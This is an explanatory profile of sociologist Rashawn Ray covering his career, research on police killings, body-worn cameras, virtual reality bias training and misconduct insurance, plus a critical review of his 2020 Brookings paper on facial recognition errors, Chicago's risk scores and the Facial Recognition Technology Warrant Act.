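# Rashawn Ray's work on race, policing and police use of AI

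## Education, university posts and policy roles

Rashawn Ray is a sociologist of race at the University of Maryland, College Park, and a senior fellow in Governance Studies at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington. He has also served on the Law Enforcement Subcommittee of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the president on AI under a 2020 US law. His work on police AI grew out of his work on policing. From the mid-2010s he wrote about police violence against Black Americans, and he directed a laboratory that helped build virtual reality training for officers. In February 2020 he published a short paper on facial recognition and algorithmic bias. A police department that buys software to pick out suspects still has to decide whom to suspect and on what grounds, a question sociologists of race studied long before such software existed.

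### University career

Ray earned a bachelor's degree in sociology, with a minor in women's studies, from the University of Memphis in 2003. He then earned a master's degree (2005) and a doctorate (2010) from Indiana University. According to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Ray, 2017), his dissertation examined class identification, or which social class people think they belong to, in the United States from the 1970s to the 2000s. The National Science Foundation supported five years of his graduate study, and the Ford Foundation supported the last year. From 2010 to 2012 he held a postdoctoral fellowship as a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation health policy scholar at the University of California's Berkeley and San Francisco campuses.

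The University of Maryland hired Ray as an assistant professor in 2012 and promoted him to associate professor with tenure in 2016 and to full professor in 2020. In 2017 he became the founding director of the Lab for Applied Social Science Research (LASSR) in the sociology department. In *Who are we*, LASSR lists elected officials, health and education organizations and police departments among its partners. The police partnerships produced the training work for which Ray is best known outside sociology. According to the university, he later led the development of a professional master's program in public safety leadership, which the sociology and criminology departments run with the university system's law school in Baltimore. He also leads the university's Anti-Black Racism Initiative and a Social Justice Alliance with Bowie State University.

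Much of his other work is for readers outside the university. From 2018 to 2022 he co-edited *Contexts*, a sociology magazine for the general public. He joined Brookings as a David M. Rubenstein Fellow in 2019 and became a senior fellow in 2021. After joining, he wrote opinion pieces much more often. In February 2017 he listed a dozen, written over almost six years, while *Curriculum Vitae* (Ray, 2021) lists about four dozen between September 2019 and August 2021, most of them for Brookings. The facial recognition paper is one of these. Ray lists it under opinion editorials, separately from his research articles, so a reader should probably weigh it as opinion.

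None of Ray's three main books is primarily about policing. *Race and Ethnic Relations in the 21st Century* (2010, revised in 2017) is a collection he edited for college courses. *How Families Matter* (2018), written with Pamela Braboy Jackson, is about race, gender and work in family life. He and Hoda Mahmoudi edited *Systemic Racism in America* (2022), which covers sociological theory, unequal education and social change.

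Ray's testimony to lawmakers turned to the police quite late. His September *Curriculum Vitae* (Ray, 2020) lists four appearances, all from that year. Two were before Congress, on data collection at a House Small Business Committee hearing about diversity among inventors, and on family stability for the Joint Economic Committee. The other two were before the Maryland General Assembly, on reparations for slavery and on hate crimes. Thirteen months later the list had nine entries, and three of the five new ones concerned police directly. He had testified in Maryland on racial equity in police reform, and to the Virginia Senate on defunding the police, no-knock warrants and qualified immunity, the doctrine that shields officers from many civil suits. In 2021 he also testified to the US House Subcommittee on Highways and Transit on virtual reality as a way to make traffic stops fairer.

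Most of his awards honor him for explaining research to the public. They include the American Sociological Association's Public Understanding of Sociology Award in 2021 and the Mani L. Bhaumik Award, which the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him in 2022 for engaging the public with science. His Andrew Carnegie Fellowship, also from 2022, instead funds future work. Maryland Today reported in *Two Professors Named Andrew Carnegie Fellows* (2022) that Ray was one of 28 recipients and received $200,000. He planned a national database that would grade each state on how far it had introduced and passed police reforms in line with the George Floyd Justice in Policing Act, a federal bill that Congress had not passed. The Carnegie Corporation, in *Rashawn Ray*, describes the more demanding aim of finding out where, when and under what circumstances such laws have reduced racial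 disparities in police killings and use of force. The grades alone could not meet that aim, because a state could earn a high grade for passing laws that had very little effect.

### The American Institutes for Research and his posts in 2026

Since 2023 Ray has also held an executive job at the American Institutes for Research (AIR), a nonprofit research organization in Arlington, Virginia. He joined AIR in 2021 as an Institute Fellow, in effect a part-time adviser, and helped build a research agenda on social justice and relations between communities and police. That year AIR launched its Equity Initiative, a plan to spend more than $100 million over five years on research and technical assistance about systemic inequity, which covered public safety and policing from the start. AIR publicly introduced Ray as one of its fellows in March 2022 (American Institutes for Research, 2022).

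AIR then hired him to run the program, announcing in *Rashawn Ray, National Expert on Racial and Social Inequity* that he would start "in February" as vice president and managing director of the initiative. The announcement gives no year, but 2023 fits best because Ray refers in it to the initiative's first two years of work, and American Institutes for Research (2023) was quoting him as vice president by that July. His title had by then become executive director, and a federal document of July 2024 lists him under the same title. He directs AIR's spending on research, technical help and partnerships, with particular attention to communities that segregation has shaped.

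The program has since grown and changed its name. In January 2024 it was still the Equity Initiative, as *The AIR Equity Initiative*, from the American Institutes for Research (AIR), shows. Two years later AIR was calling it the AIR Opportunity Fund, with a commitment of $225 million, and AIR's *The AIR Opportunity Fund* still names Ray as its head. AIR now writes of expanding opportunity, where it previously wrote of systemic inequity. AIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* still lists public safety and policing as one of the fund's four areas, alongside education, workforce development and community health, so Ray funds research on policing as well as producing it.

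As of summer 2026, Ray held three posts. American Institutes for Research (AIR), in *Rashawn Ray*, lists him as vice president and executive director of the fund, a professor at Maryland and a senior fellow at Brookings. The Brookings Institution, in its own *Rashawn Ray*, confirms the Maryland and Brookings posts but omits AIR. Both organizations also mention outside advisory work, some of it related to his interest in algorithms. He has served on a Maryland governor's task force on bias in property valuation, including the software that estimates home values, and he advises the technology company Meta as a member of its Global Policy Council.

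It is less clear whether he still runs LASSR. Brookings lists the directorship among his past positions. The American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM), a research group, and the University of Maryland's media office both list it as current in profiles titled *Rashawn Ray*. But the Maryland profile also says he still co-edits *Contexts*, a job he left in 2022, so it is weak evidence. Rutgers, in *Rashawn Ray, Ph.D*, uses the phrase "founding executive director", which would be true whether or not he still runs the lab. Brookings appears to be right. If so, he left the post some time after the winter of 2022–23, when AIR still introduced him as the lab's executive director, but none of these institutions gives a date.

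### From class and health to policing

Ray's early publications have little to do with the police. He wrote about adult siblings, how men's jobs affect whether they meet their families' expectations, and how Black and white fraternity men treat women. With Matthew Hunt, he tracked which social class Black Americans identified with from 1974 to 2010. After the fellowship in California, he wrote more about health, including why middle-class Black women exercise less, how neighborhoods affect children's play, and whether mobile phones could help reduce obesity.

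Ray first wrote about criminal suspicion in his journalism. In March 2012 he wrote a short piece for the *New York Times* on the American inability "to Separate Black Male from Criminal", and in May 2015 one for Public Radio International on why Freddie Gray, a young Black man who died after an arrest in Baltimore, had run from the police. His scholarly work on the subject began in 2016 with "Why Police Kill Black Males with Impunity", a *Journal of Urban Health* paper in which Keon Gilbert and Ray applied public health theory and critical race theory to police killings. Ray was, in a sense, using his existing approach on a new subject. A press description that he reproduces on his website also links health and policing, describing him as a specialist in why both police and disease harm African Americans more than whites.

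For some years Ray studied policing alongside his earlier subjects. In 2017 he and two colleagues published a paper on how Black and white people judge body-worn cameras, and he co-wrote studies of Twitter activism after the police killing of Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. He also lists articles from that year on school gardens, children's screen time and whether a family dog makes Washington children more active. But of the eight articles and reports he lists for 2020 and 2021, including one then under review, six concern policing or criminal justice. They include work on the health of people who live in areas where police have killed someone, on who pays when cities settle misconduct claims, and a reform report that he edited with Brent Orrell for a joint working group of Brookings and the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank.

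Ray's grant funding shifted toward policing before his articles did. In early 2017, none of the research grants with a stated sum on his list exceeded $30,000, and none was for the study of police. By September 2020 he listed three police projects, all shared with colleagues, worth just under $1 million in total. His stated research interests changed last. In both February 2017 and September 2020, he listed them as social psychology, race relations, race-class-gender, family and health policy. "Policing and Criminal Justice Reform" appears only in the October 2021 list, five years after his article with Gilbert.

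AI comes up by name only three times among the publications and talks that Ray had listed by October 2021: in the facial recognition paper, a 2019 talk at a technology event in Washington and a 2020 panel at Brookings on race and artificial intelligence. His claim to expertise on police AI therefore rests mainly on his knowledge of policing.

### Cameras, bias and face searches

A body-worn camera clips to an officer's uniform and records encounters with the public. Officers usually start the recording themselves, and department rules determine when the camera must record, how long the footage is kept and who may see it.

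Implicit bias means associations about social groups that can affect a person's judgment without intent. An officer who sincerely rejects racism may still see the same hand movement as more threatening from a Black driver than from a white one. Psychologists usually test for such associations with timed sorting tasks on a computer, and they disagree about how well the scores predict behavior.

Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in a system's errors or outcomes between groups of people. It does not require a prejudiced programmer. Software that has learned mostly from photographs of white men may make more mistakes with everyone else. Outcomes can also differ when error rates are equal. If a face-matching program errs equally often for every group, but the police hold far more photographs of Black residents, more innocent Black people will still turn up among the possible matches.

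A facial recognition search compares a picture of an unknown person, called the probe image, with a database of faces and returns possible matches. The probe image might be a still from a shop's security camera or a photo from a witness's phone. Software finds the face, adjusts it to a standard size and position, and converts it into a long list of numbers called a template. The software has learned from a large number of photographs to produce similar templates for pictures of the same person and dissimilar templates for pictures of different people.

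The enrollment database is a collection of identified faces, often booking photographs or driver's license pictures, each with its own template. The software computes a similarity score between the probe's template *x* and every stored template *y*. A common choice is the cosine of the angle between the two templates, treated as vectors, *x·y* / (|*x*||*y*|), which is closer to 1 the more alike they are. The program then ranks the faces and returns either a fixed number of them or all those above a threshold. A human examiner reviews these candidates and may reject them all. If the examiner picks one, investigators have a lead, but they still need other evidence that this person committed the crime.

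A face recognition search can miss the right person or return the wrong one. Raising the match threshold reduces wrong matches but increases misses. At a given threshold, a larger database produces more wrong matches. If two different people score above the threshold once in 100,000 comparisons, a search of one million faces will return about ten wrong candidates on average. A system that always returns its top twenty faces will do so even when the person in the probe image is not in the database.

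## Studies of police conduct and virtual reality training

### Institutional causes of police killings

Ray attributes police killings more to institutions than to the attitudes of individual officers. He and Keon Gilbert, a public health researcher then at Saint Louis University, set out this view in a 2016 paper on "justifiable homicides", killings that the authorities rule lawful. They used public health critical race praxis, a method for tracing illness and early death to racism in laws, institutions and neighborhoods. They argue that Americans have long treated Black males as criminals, and that this has led to heavier policing and worse chances in life.

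In *Police shootings of black males* (2015), Saint Louis University's press release about the paper, Gilbert adds that the label "justifiable" hides how an officer decided to use force. He notes that police are as likely to kill high-income Black people as low-income ones, which counts against poverty as the main explanation. He wanted better data, an end to stop and frisk, independent review boards, body-worn cameras, officer retraining, and health services for heavily policed neighborhoods.

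Much of the evidence concerns police stops. New York police made nearly 700,000 stops in 2011, about half of them of Black people, and found contraband in only 2%. Ray adds in a later policy brief, *Restructuring Civilian Payouts for Police Misconduct*, that officers were more likely to find contraband on the white people they stopped. He infers that officers judge white people by behavior and Black people by race. That is a reasonable reading, but the rates at which officers found contraband cannot prove it alone, because an average over all stops does not show how much suspicion an officer needed in borderline cases, where a double standard would operate.

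Ray's figures on the killings themselves are less consistent. In June 2020 he wrote that police kill someone every 20 hours, which works out to about 440 deaths a year. In the later brief he wrote that they kill someone every eight hours, which works out to about 1,100. He also complains there that the federal government keeps no comprehensive count.

Ray has worked on two reforms, cameras and training, even though equipping or teaching officers one at a time should not achieve much if the causes are institutional.

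### Body-worn cameras

Ray's research on cameras comes from Prince George's County, Maryland, a majority-Black county outside Washington. In *Can Cameras Stop the Killings?*, Ray, Marsh and Powelson (2017) asked residents what they thought of police treatment and body-worn cameras, in what Ray later described as interviews. Nonwhite residents reported more fear of the police and more mistreatment by them than white residents did.

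The authors sorted people into two kinds of camera supporter and two kinds of skeptic. "Police supporters" expected footage to show the public how hard the job is, while "citizen supporters" expected it to hold officers to account. "Privacy skeptics" worried that cameras would put officers at greater risk, and "structural skeptics" thought cameras would not change the balance of power between police and residents. The abstract does not give the number of people interviewed or say how Black and white residents divided among the four groups. It does report a racial gap in fear and mistreatment, but a person who fears the police could support cameras in the hope that footage will restrain officers, or be skeptical because they doubt anyone will act on it.

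The Center for Policing Equity's *Body Cameras Do Not Increase Community Trust in Baltimore* describes a separate set of interviews with 68 Black residents of Baltimore after Freddie Gray's death. Many were unimpressed by body cameras and distressed when damning footage led to no action. The title overstates the findings, because interviews with 68 people cannot measure how cameras affect a city's trust. The interviews do explain why someone might want a recording and still expect little from it.

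Ray supports body cameras but has structural doubts about them. FOX 5 DC's *New push for body cameras for PGPD officers after officer-involved shooting* quoted him in 2020, a week after a county officer without a camera shot and killed a handcuffed man. Five years after the pilot program that Ray's research had helped to start, only 80 of more than 1,500 officers had cameras, a delay he called "inexcusable". He cited his 2015 research, in which nearly 66% of respondents thought cameras would be useful, though the news report doesn't make clear whether they were residents, officers or both. In his later brief, he objected that some departments make families and journalists wait for a court to release footage.

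The 2017 article is about opinions, so it doesn't show whether officers behave differently on camera. Meils reported in the university's student newspaper that Ray and his colleague Kris Marsh would test this next, in the county's pilot. The best evidence on conduct comes from *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, for which Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock worked with the police department in neighboring Washington, DC, as it introduced the cameras.

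In the trial, the researchers grouped 2,224 officers by police district and background, then randomly assigned 1,189 to wear cameras and 1,035 to work without them. They followed both groups for about seven months after cameras arrived in each district, using official records of use of force, complaints, arrests and prosecutions. Officers largely kept to their assignments. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, and those without uploaded 14, presumably because a few had obtained cameras anyway.

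Cameras made no detectable difference to uses of force or complaints. The main estimates, per 1,000 officers per year, were 74 more uses of force (standard error 87) and 57 more complaints (standard error 41). The 95% confidence interval for force runs from roughly 97 fewer incidents to 245 more, so a modest reduction remains possible, but a large improvement in Washington is unlikely.

Yokum and colleagues considered several ways they might have missed an effect. Officers with and without cameras answered about a third of calls together, so the cameras could have restrained both groups. But force and complaints did not change in either group when the cameras arrived. Bystanders filming on their phones might already have restrained officers, but the researchers also found no effect at night, when fewer people film. They also could not attribute the result to officers leaving cameras off,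 because the number of videos closely matched the number of calls. The study's measure of force was weaker, because officers reported their own use of it. If cameras made officers report incidents they would once have left out, their reports could hide a real fall in force. The researchers thought a large hidden effect was implausible.

In earlier trials elsewhere, police use of force rose at some sites and fell at others. The Washington result fits the views of Ray's structural skeptics better than those of his citizen supporters, at least on deterrence. It has much less bearing on footage as evidence, because the researchers had only partial court data and did not test what happens when a city releases recordings quickly, the part of camera policy that Ray most wants to change.

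### Virtual reality and implicit bias training

LASSR's virtual reality program began in 2017. In 2021, Ray reported in written testimony to a House subcommittee, *Using Virtual Reality to Improve Equity and Objectivity in Policing*, that the lab had built more than 100 scenarios and had trained or worked with over 2,000 officers. Some scenarios involve robberies, domestic incidents or suspicious people, but the one he describes most fully is an ordinary traffic stop. Traffic stops are the only contact many people have with the police, and officers rarely get to practice them.

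In the simulation, an officer wearing a headset has stopped a car for driving 67 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The officer first decides whether to run the driver's license. If the officer does and the license is suspended, the driver reacts and the two discuss it. The officer can then let the driver go without a warning, give a spoken or written warning, issue a citation, or investigate further. An officer who investigates may find marijuana residue and must then choose among similar outcomes, with arrest now the most severe. The officer talks to the driver throughout the stop.

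The script stays the same, but the driver may be a man or a woman, played by a white, Black or Latino actor, and the setting may be urban, suburban or rural. In some versions the same actor speaks with and without a French, West African or Spanish accent. If the lab assigns these versions at random, any average difference in how severely officers treat Black and white drivers should come from the driver, since the offense is identical. Researchers cannot make that comparison with real traffic records, because no two stops are alike.

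When different actors play the Black driver and the white driver, officers may be responding to one actor's voice or manner, and a study with only a few actors cannot easily separate that from the effect of race. The accent scenarios avoid this problem by using the same actor. The other scenarios need many actors, or statistics that allow for the differences between them. Ray was evidently aware of the problem, since the bibliography of his testimony includes a 2012 paper on it by Judd, Westfall and Kenny.

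At up to three points in the stop, the researchers score how severe the officer's action is and how respectful the accompanying speech. They also record:

- heart rate, from a fitness tracker on the wrist
- stress in the officer's voice
- where the officer looks
- body movement, including the distance kept from the driver
- how fast the officer reaches for a replica gun, which carries its own tracker

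The researchers match these readings to events in the scenario to see, for instance, whether an officer's heart rate rose before or after the driver began to argue. Officers also answer questions about their attitudes, sleep, work and eating habits, and afterwards explain what they did. A supervisor can then go through the recording with them. The measurements don't show why an officer reacted, since a faster pulse might come from fear of the driver or from being watched by a sociologist.

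The Lab for Applied Social Science Research's undated page *Virtual Reality Program with Police Officers* describes a version that responds to the officer's voice and uses machine learning to generate the civilian's replies. This is probably better practice for conversation, but it makes the experiment less controlled, because two officers who phrase a question differently will get different answers and may no longer be facing the same test.

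Ray's September 2020 curriculum vitae lists two grants for this work. He, Long Doan and Robert Koulish received $360,000 for 2018–2021 from an "Undisclosed Tech Company" for "Virtual Reality Simulations and Police Officer Decision Making". The Prince George's County Police Department gave $167,662 for 2017–2019 to evaluate implicit bias training with its officers, a project that Marsh led with Ray as co-investigator.

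No published results from either project have surfaced. Ray's curriculum vitae lists talks on the virtual reality work from 2018, including "Physiological Responses to Police Encounters" at the American Sociological Association, but no paper from either grant. His testimony contains no outcome data. In his later brief, he writes that the lab's experiments show that officers of every race "hold pervasive implicit biases against Blacks". This may well be true, but readers can't check it because he cites no publication and doesn't describe the sample or give the size of the effect.

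The financial interests involved make publication more important. The lab designed the program, evaluates it and had set prices for supplying it to departments. An unnamed company paid for part of the research, and the county police paid for a study of their own officers' training. Such arrangements are common in applied research and do not imply that anyone distorted the findings, but outsiders would normally want to see the data. Farrell (2021) reported for the university that in October 2021 LASSR also became a partner in virtual reality training from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. No public information connects Jigsaw to the earlier grant from the unnamed company.

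Ray told Congress that he believed the program "is the answer" to bias in traffic stops. In his brief, he is much more guarded about implicit bias training in general, which he has led for police since 2015. He calls such training meaningful but limited, a "micro-level solution" to a structural problem, and thinks it will work fully only if officers face consequences for acting on their biases. The two positions are compatible if repeated practice in a simulator has an effect that a talk about bias does not, which would also need testing.

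The important test of the training is how officers behave on the job afterward. A department could train a randomly chosen half of its officers first, as Washington did with its cameras, and compare the two halves' searches, citations, use of force and complaints over the following year. Neither the testimony nor the brief cites such a field test for bias training or virtual reality. Ray offers Congress good evidence of racial disparities in stops and a plausible account of how practice might reduce them.

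Other work on virtual reality has similar limits. Tucker (2024), in *VR Can Boost Police Officer Empathy, UMD Study Finds*, reports on a separate University of Maryland study in which officers trained in headsets for encounters with people in mental health crises. The officers reported high levels of empathy, but they may still handle a frightening call as they did before the training. Alanis and Pyram, in *From simulations to real-world operations*, want police academies to use virtual reality more but call it understudied.

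### Who pays for misconduct

Ray's main proposal for changing policing as an institution is financial. He published it in *Sociological Forum* in 2020 and argued for it to a wider audience in Brookings' *Why police department insurances are the key to progress on police reform* (2020). When police kill or injure someone, the family typically sues the city, the department, the chief and the officers. The city hires lawyers, who work out whether a trial or a settlement would cost less. If the city settles, the money usually comes from its general fund, which also pays for things like schools and roads. The police budget stays the same, and the officer usually pays nothing.

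Under Ray's plan, the department would carry liability insurance and the insurer would pay the family. The insurer would base the premium partly on the department's record of misconduct, much as malpractice insurers charge more to doctors who are often sued. After a bad year, the insurer could raise the premium or refuse to renew. A chief would then have a financial reason to remove an officer who keeps generating claims, and a document from the insurer to justify the removal. Ray expects this to reduce police killings, and the city could spend what it saves on education and jobs.

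The 2020 version does not specify whose budget the premium comes from. In *How to Fix the Financial Gymnastics of Police Misconduct Settlements*, Ray (2021) argues that the police department should pay it, and that the city should not automatically give the department more money when the premium rises. He also became more supportive of insurance for individual officers. In 2020 he had argued that relying on officers' own policies or pensions would free the department of responsibility and probably raise too little, given that Cleveland paid $6 million over the death of 12-year-old Tamir Rice. By 2021 he was recommending officers' policies as a possible supplement, and he praised a Minneapolis proposal under which an officer's policy would cover the increase in the department's premium.

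He gives two examples of insurers changing a department. In Niota, Tennessee, two of the town's three officers were involved in beating a motorist in 2011. Niota's insurance pool told the town to remove them or lose coverage, and the town fired them. Maywood, California, ran up more than $15 million in settlements in five years. Its police department failed to carry out the insurer's plan for dealing with misconduct, lost its coverage and closed in 2010. These cases show that an insurer can force a small town to act, but not that insured departments kill fewer people.

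The main objection is that a city can reimburse the department. Suppose a settlement raises a department's premium from $2 million to $2.6 million. The chief has to find the extra $600,000 if the council holds the police budget steady, but if the council raises the budget by that amount, taxpayers cover the increase and the chief loses nothing.

Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, studied 100 law enforcement agencies and found, according to Type Investigations (2022), that budgeting practices shield at least 80% of them from any financial effect of payouts. In Minneapolis, for example, the police department contributes to a central fund for settlements, but the city provides the money for those contributions and covers any excess, according to an article for the LPE Project, a forum on law and political economy. Plaintiffs there won $45 million between 2003 and 2019, an average of $2.81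 million a year, which equals 0.14% of the city's 2020 budget.

Ray responds to this objection with the 2021 rule against automatic increases, which would require a council to weigh the premium when the department asks for more money. The rule meets the objection only if councils follow it, and they would be under most pressure to break it just after a scandal, when the premium has jumped and the chief is warning of fewer patrols. A law fixing the police share in advance would be harder to evade than a budgeting principle, but Ray does not propose one.

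A second objection is that much of the country already has this system. According to an opinion article in The Hill, the vast majority of US municipalities buy liability insurance that covers police misconduct, and the insurer pays when they settle. Ray partly conceded this in 2021, writing that some payouts come from insurance, particularly in smaller places. His own leading example supports the objection, because Ferguson's insurer paid Michael Brown's family $1.5 million. Insurance did not prevent that killing, although one case is little evidence of its average effect. The proposal would change most in the big cities that pay claims themselves, but a premium would be a small part of their very large budgets.

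Researchers can study whether insurance improves police conduct by comparing insured cities with those that pay claims from their own funds. John Rappaport, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was studying whether the self-funded cities hold officers less accountable when NPR interviewed him in 2016 for a story that LAist carried. He doubted that requiring officers to carry individual policies would work, and he knew of no department that required them.

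Even when an insurer forces an officer out, the officer may find work elsewhere. Timothy Loehmann, who shot Tamir Rice, had resigned from another police department after a poor evaluation before joining Cleveland's, and a third department hired him in 2018, after Cleveland fired him. Several of Maywood's officers had also left other forces over misconduct. Ray supports a national database of such officers, and his insurance plan probably needs one, since without it premiums in one town may only push risky officers to the next.

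## The 2020 paper on facial recognition and algorithmic bias

In February 2020, the Brookings Institution published Ray's paper *5 questions policymakers should ask about facial recognition* in a series on AI and bias. The short paper, written for legislators, discusses software that police departments were starting to buy. It covers drones, street-light sensors, doorbell cameras and risk scores as well as facial recognition.

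### Ray's case for a moratorium

Ray thinks AI could help police solve crimes, save money and reduce racial disparities, and he cites research suggesting that machine learning can improve bail decisions. But he objects to how departments acquire it. Companies offer trials of lightly regulated products, and departments short of money find these offers hard to refuse. By 2016, police could search databases containing the faces of more than half of American adults. About 60% of white survey respondents trusted the police to use facial recognition, compared with slightly over 40% of Black respondents.

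He proposes keeping AI out of decisions in criminal cases until it becomes more accurate. He also proposes a moratorium on full-scale use while a third party, such as a university research center, analyzes data from pilot studies and compares policing outcomes under existing methods with outcomes under AI.

Ray doesn't say how accurate facial recognition must be, or who would decide. The proposals also conflict, because a pilot in which detectives act on the results already lets AI influence criminal cases. Police could avoid this by running searches on solved cases, where they know the right answer and nobody risks arrest. That would measure accuracy, but only a field test would show how policing changes.

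Ray also raises concerns that more accurate software would not resolve, such as unequal surveillance. In 2017, police used geofencing, which collects phone and social media data in a set area, to monitor activists protesting a Confederate statue at the University of North Carolina. Many people asked why the police had not watched white supremacists in the same way.

### The five questions

Ray first asks whether residents have had a say in police use of a technology. He wants police to tell them about it before its rollout, through local media, mail or social media, and to take questions and suggestions. He thinks a town hall alone is not enough. San Diego installed street lights with sensors in 2016, promoting them as a way to save energy, and the police later used them to record video and solve crimes. Under Ray's proposal, the police would have had to announce that use first, although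 residents could not have vetoed it.

Ray's second question is what safeguards ensure that the technology works and that officers use it properly. His main example is a federal warrant bill. He also wants penalties for agencies and companies that break the rules, but does not specify any.

The third question, on bias, is the most demanding for vendors. They would have to test their algorithms on representative samples and show that the software works similarly across race, gender and combinations of the two. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that evaluates face recognition software, could set up a panel to review the results, as academic journals do with articles.

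Ray wants privacy protection that goes "beyond consent". He says people should know how long police and vendors keep their data and what they use it for, and that rules should limit what algorithms can reveal by linking records. His model of consent is an officer announcing that a body-worn camera is on, but this only gives notice, since the other person can't turn the camera off. Someone walking past a facial recognition camera has even less choice, so limits on storage and use would protect that person more than the warning signs Ray also recommends.

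The fifth question, whether AI can help train officers, does not restrain anyone. Ray's example is LASSR, a lab he directed at the time that provided virtual reality training of this kind, so a legislator who puts the question to vendors is asking for a product his own lab offered. Ray discloses his role, but he cites no result to support his claim that such work helps reduce bias in policing.

### Errors in face matching

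Ray's best evidence is a NIST study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people. Ray summarizes it as finding lower accuracy for women than for men and for Black people than for white people. This summary is only partly right because it merges two kinds of error.

A false positive occurs when the software matches photos of two different people. False positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, although the hundredfold gap was between people born in different countries, in immigration application photos. Women had higher rates than men. In US mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates, and Black and Asian people also had elevated rates.

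A false negative occurs when the software fails to link two photos of the same person. False negative rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and in the mugshots they were lowest for Black and white people. In poorer-quality border photos, they were generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. With good photos, then, the software found Black people who were in the database about as reliably as white people. But it was more likely to mistake a Black person than a white person for someone else, an error that can lead to a wrongful arrest.

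Grother and colleagues report two findings that Ray omits. First, some highly accurate search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between demographic groups. Second, in many investigations the software has no threshold and always returns a fixed number of candidates, say 50, so group differences in its false positive rate no longer matter and the result depends on the human examiner. Examiners vary widely in skill, and their accuracy can depend on their own race and sex as well as those of the people pictured. Although the number of candidates is the same for every group, software that scores strangers from one group as more alike should still give the examiner more convincing lookalikes for that group.

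Ray also cites a study in which software misclassified Black women's gender more than 33% of the time. Joy Buolamwini's research at MIT first drew wide attention to such error gaps, according to the Brookings Institution's *Mandating fairness and accuracy assessments for law enforcement facial recognition systems*. But Grother and colleagues object that the two studies people usually cite did not test face recognition. Gender software sorts a single photo into a category, while a facial recognition search compares templates from two photos, so a program could label a woman male in both photos and still match them correctly.

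Ray's most memorable examples involve Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching software. In 2019 the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group campaigning for a moratorium, compared 188 New England athletes with 20,000 arrest photos and got false matches for 27. The group called this nearly one in six, but it is closer to one in seven. Route Fifty's *Facial Recognition Software Incorrectly Flags 26 State Lawmakers as Criminals, ACLU Says* (2019) describes a test by the group's California counterpart, which got false matches for 26 of the state's 120 legislators. Vice reported that the California test used 25,000 arrest photos. Ray writes that the software labeled these people "as criminals", but people in arrest photos have not necessarily been convicted.

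Ray leaves out Amazon's reply. In its California test, the ACLU used the default setting, which returns matches at 80% confidence. Amazon recommends that police use at least 99% and have a person make the final decision. An Amazon spokeswoman accused the ACLU of "knowingly misusing" the product, and Business Insider reported a similar objection to the athletes test. Amazon is right that a higher threshold would return fewer matches, but 80% was its own default, and police departments can keep that setting despite the recommendation.

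Small error rates add up quickly when software makes many comparisons, as in the California test. Checking 120 legislators against 25,000 photos takes three million comparisons. If each of the 26 misidentified legislators matched only one photo, the software was wrong about once in 115,000 comparisons, yet it matched about one legislator in five to a stranger's arrest photo.

Neither test, as reported, compared error rates by race, so the two tests are better evidence of error than of racial bias. An earlier ACLU test, in which Rekognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress, is more relevant to bias because the false matches disproportionately involved people of color. Ray also mentions that New York police used pictures of actors such as Woody Harrelson when surveillance footage was blurry, a practice that better software would not prevent.

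### Chicago's risk scores and leaving out race

Just after a sentence about courts that score people before releasing them from prison, Ray describes Chicago's Strategic Subject List and its successor as predicting who might commit more crime after an arrest. They were actually police tools that estimated a person's chance of being the victim or the offender in a shooting within 18 months, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The police had already ended the program in November 2019.

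The inspector general called the scores unreliable, as Ray reports, but explained that this meant they were an inadequate basis for police operations, not that they were statistically unreliable. The police had not updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. Some records were plainly wrong, including crimes dated after a person's death, though such errors affected few people. Officers also misunderstood the list. About 16% of the people on it were confirmed gang members, but one district commander thought about 95% were members or associates.

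Ray suggests that Chicago's software reproduced human prejudice. The inspector general did not test for racial bias, but found that it could have entered because the model counted arrests whether or not they led to a conviction. If officers arrested Black residents more readily than others for the same behavior, Black residents would get higher scores.

Ray also claims that leaving race out of a model, as Chicago did, may produce more bias than including it. He does not explain why, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose 100 people in a lightly policed group have a past arrest, and 20 of them are later involved in a shooting. In a heavily policed group, where officers make arrests for less, 200 people have a past arrest and 20 are later involved in a shooting. A model that uses arrests but not race would put everyone's risk at 40 in 300, or about 13%. The actual risk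 is 20% in the first group and 10% in the second, so the model overstates the risk for the people whom police arrest too readily, and including race could correct this.

The correction works only if the outcome is recorded fairly. Police probably learn of most shootings, whoever is involved. If the model predicted future arrests, adding race would make its predictions reflect the fact that officers arrest one group more often, and the bias would return. A department that scored people differently by race would also invite a constitutional challenge. Chicago's last version instead dropped narcotics arrests, which depend heavily on where officers patrol.

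### The Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act

Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced this bill in November 2019, and Ray calls it "a good step forward". By his account, police would need a judge's approval to use facial recognition for more than 72 hours, and the approval would last no more than 30 days. He has the time limits right, but he makes the bill sound much broader than it was.

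The bill applied only to federal agencies, and only when they tracked a particular person. Reason's *Senators Introduce Bill To Limit Facial Recognition Technology* quotes a provision that let agents identify someone without a warrant if they made no attempt to track the person afterward. Ray's examples mostly concern local police or one-time searches, neither of which the bill would have restricted. He points out two loopholes, repeated use for just under 72 hours and claims of national security, but misses this larger gap.

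The sponsors had also considered the kind of pause that Ray wanted. According to the transcript of the Brookings Institution's December 2019 event *How to Build Guardrails for Facial Recognition Technology*, a moderator asked them why they preferred testing to a moratorium. Lee replied that agencies could use the software and "work the kinks out" while NIST tested it. Coons argued that the technology would not improve under a total ban.

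The U.S. Senate's *Ethical Use of Facial Recognition Act* (2020) was closer to Ray's position. It would have suspended government use until a commission recommended limits. The bill dates from the same month as Ray's paper, according to Nextgov's *Senators Call for a Moratorium on Government’s Use of Facial Recognition* (2020), so he may have finished writing before it existed. The Warrant Act did not get past the Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *Facial Recognition Technology Warrant Act of 2019* (2019).

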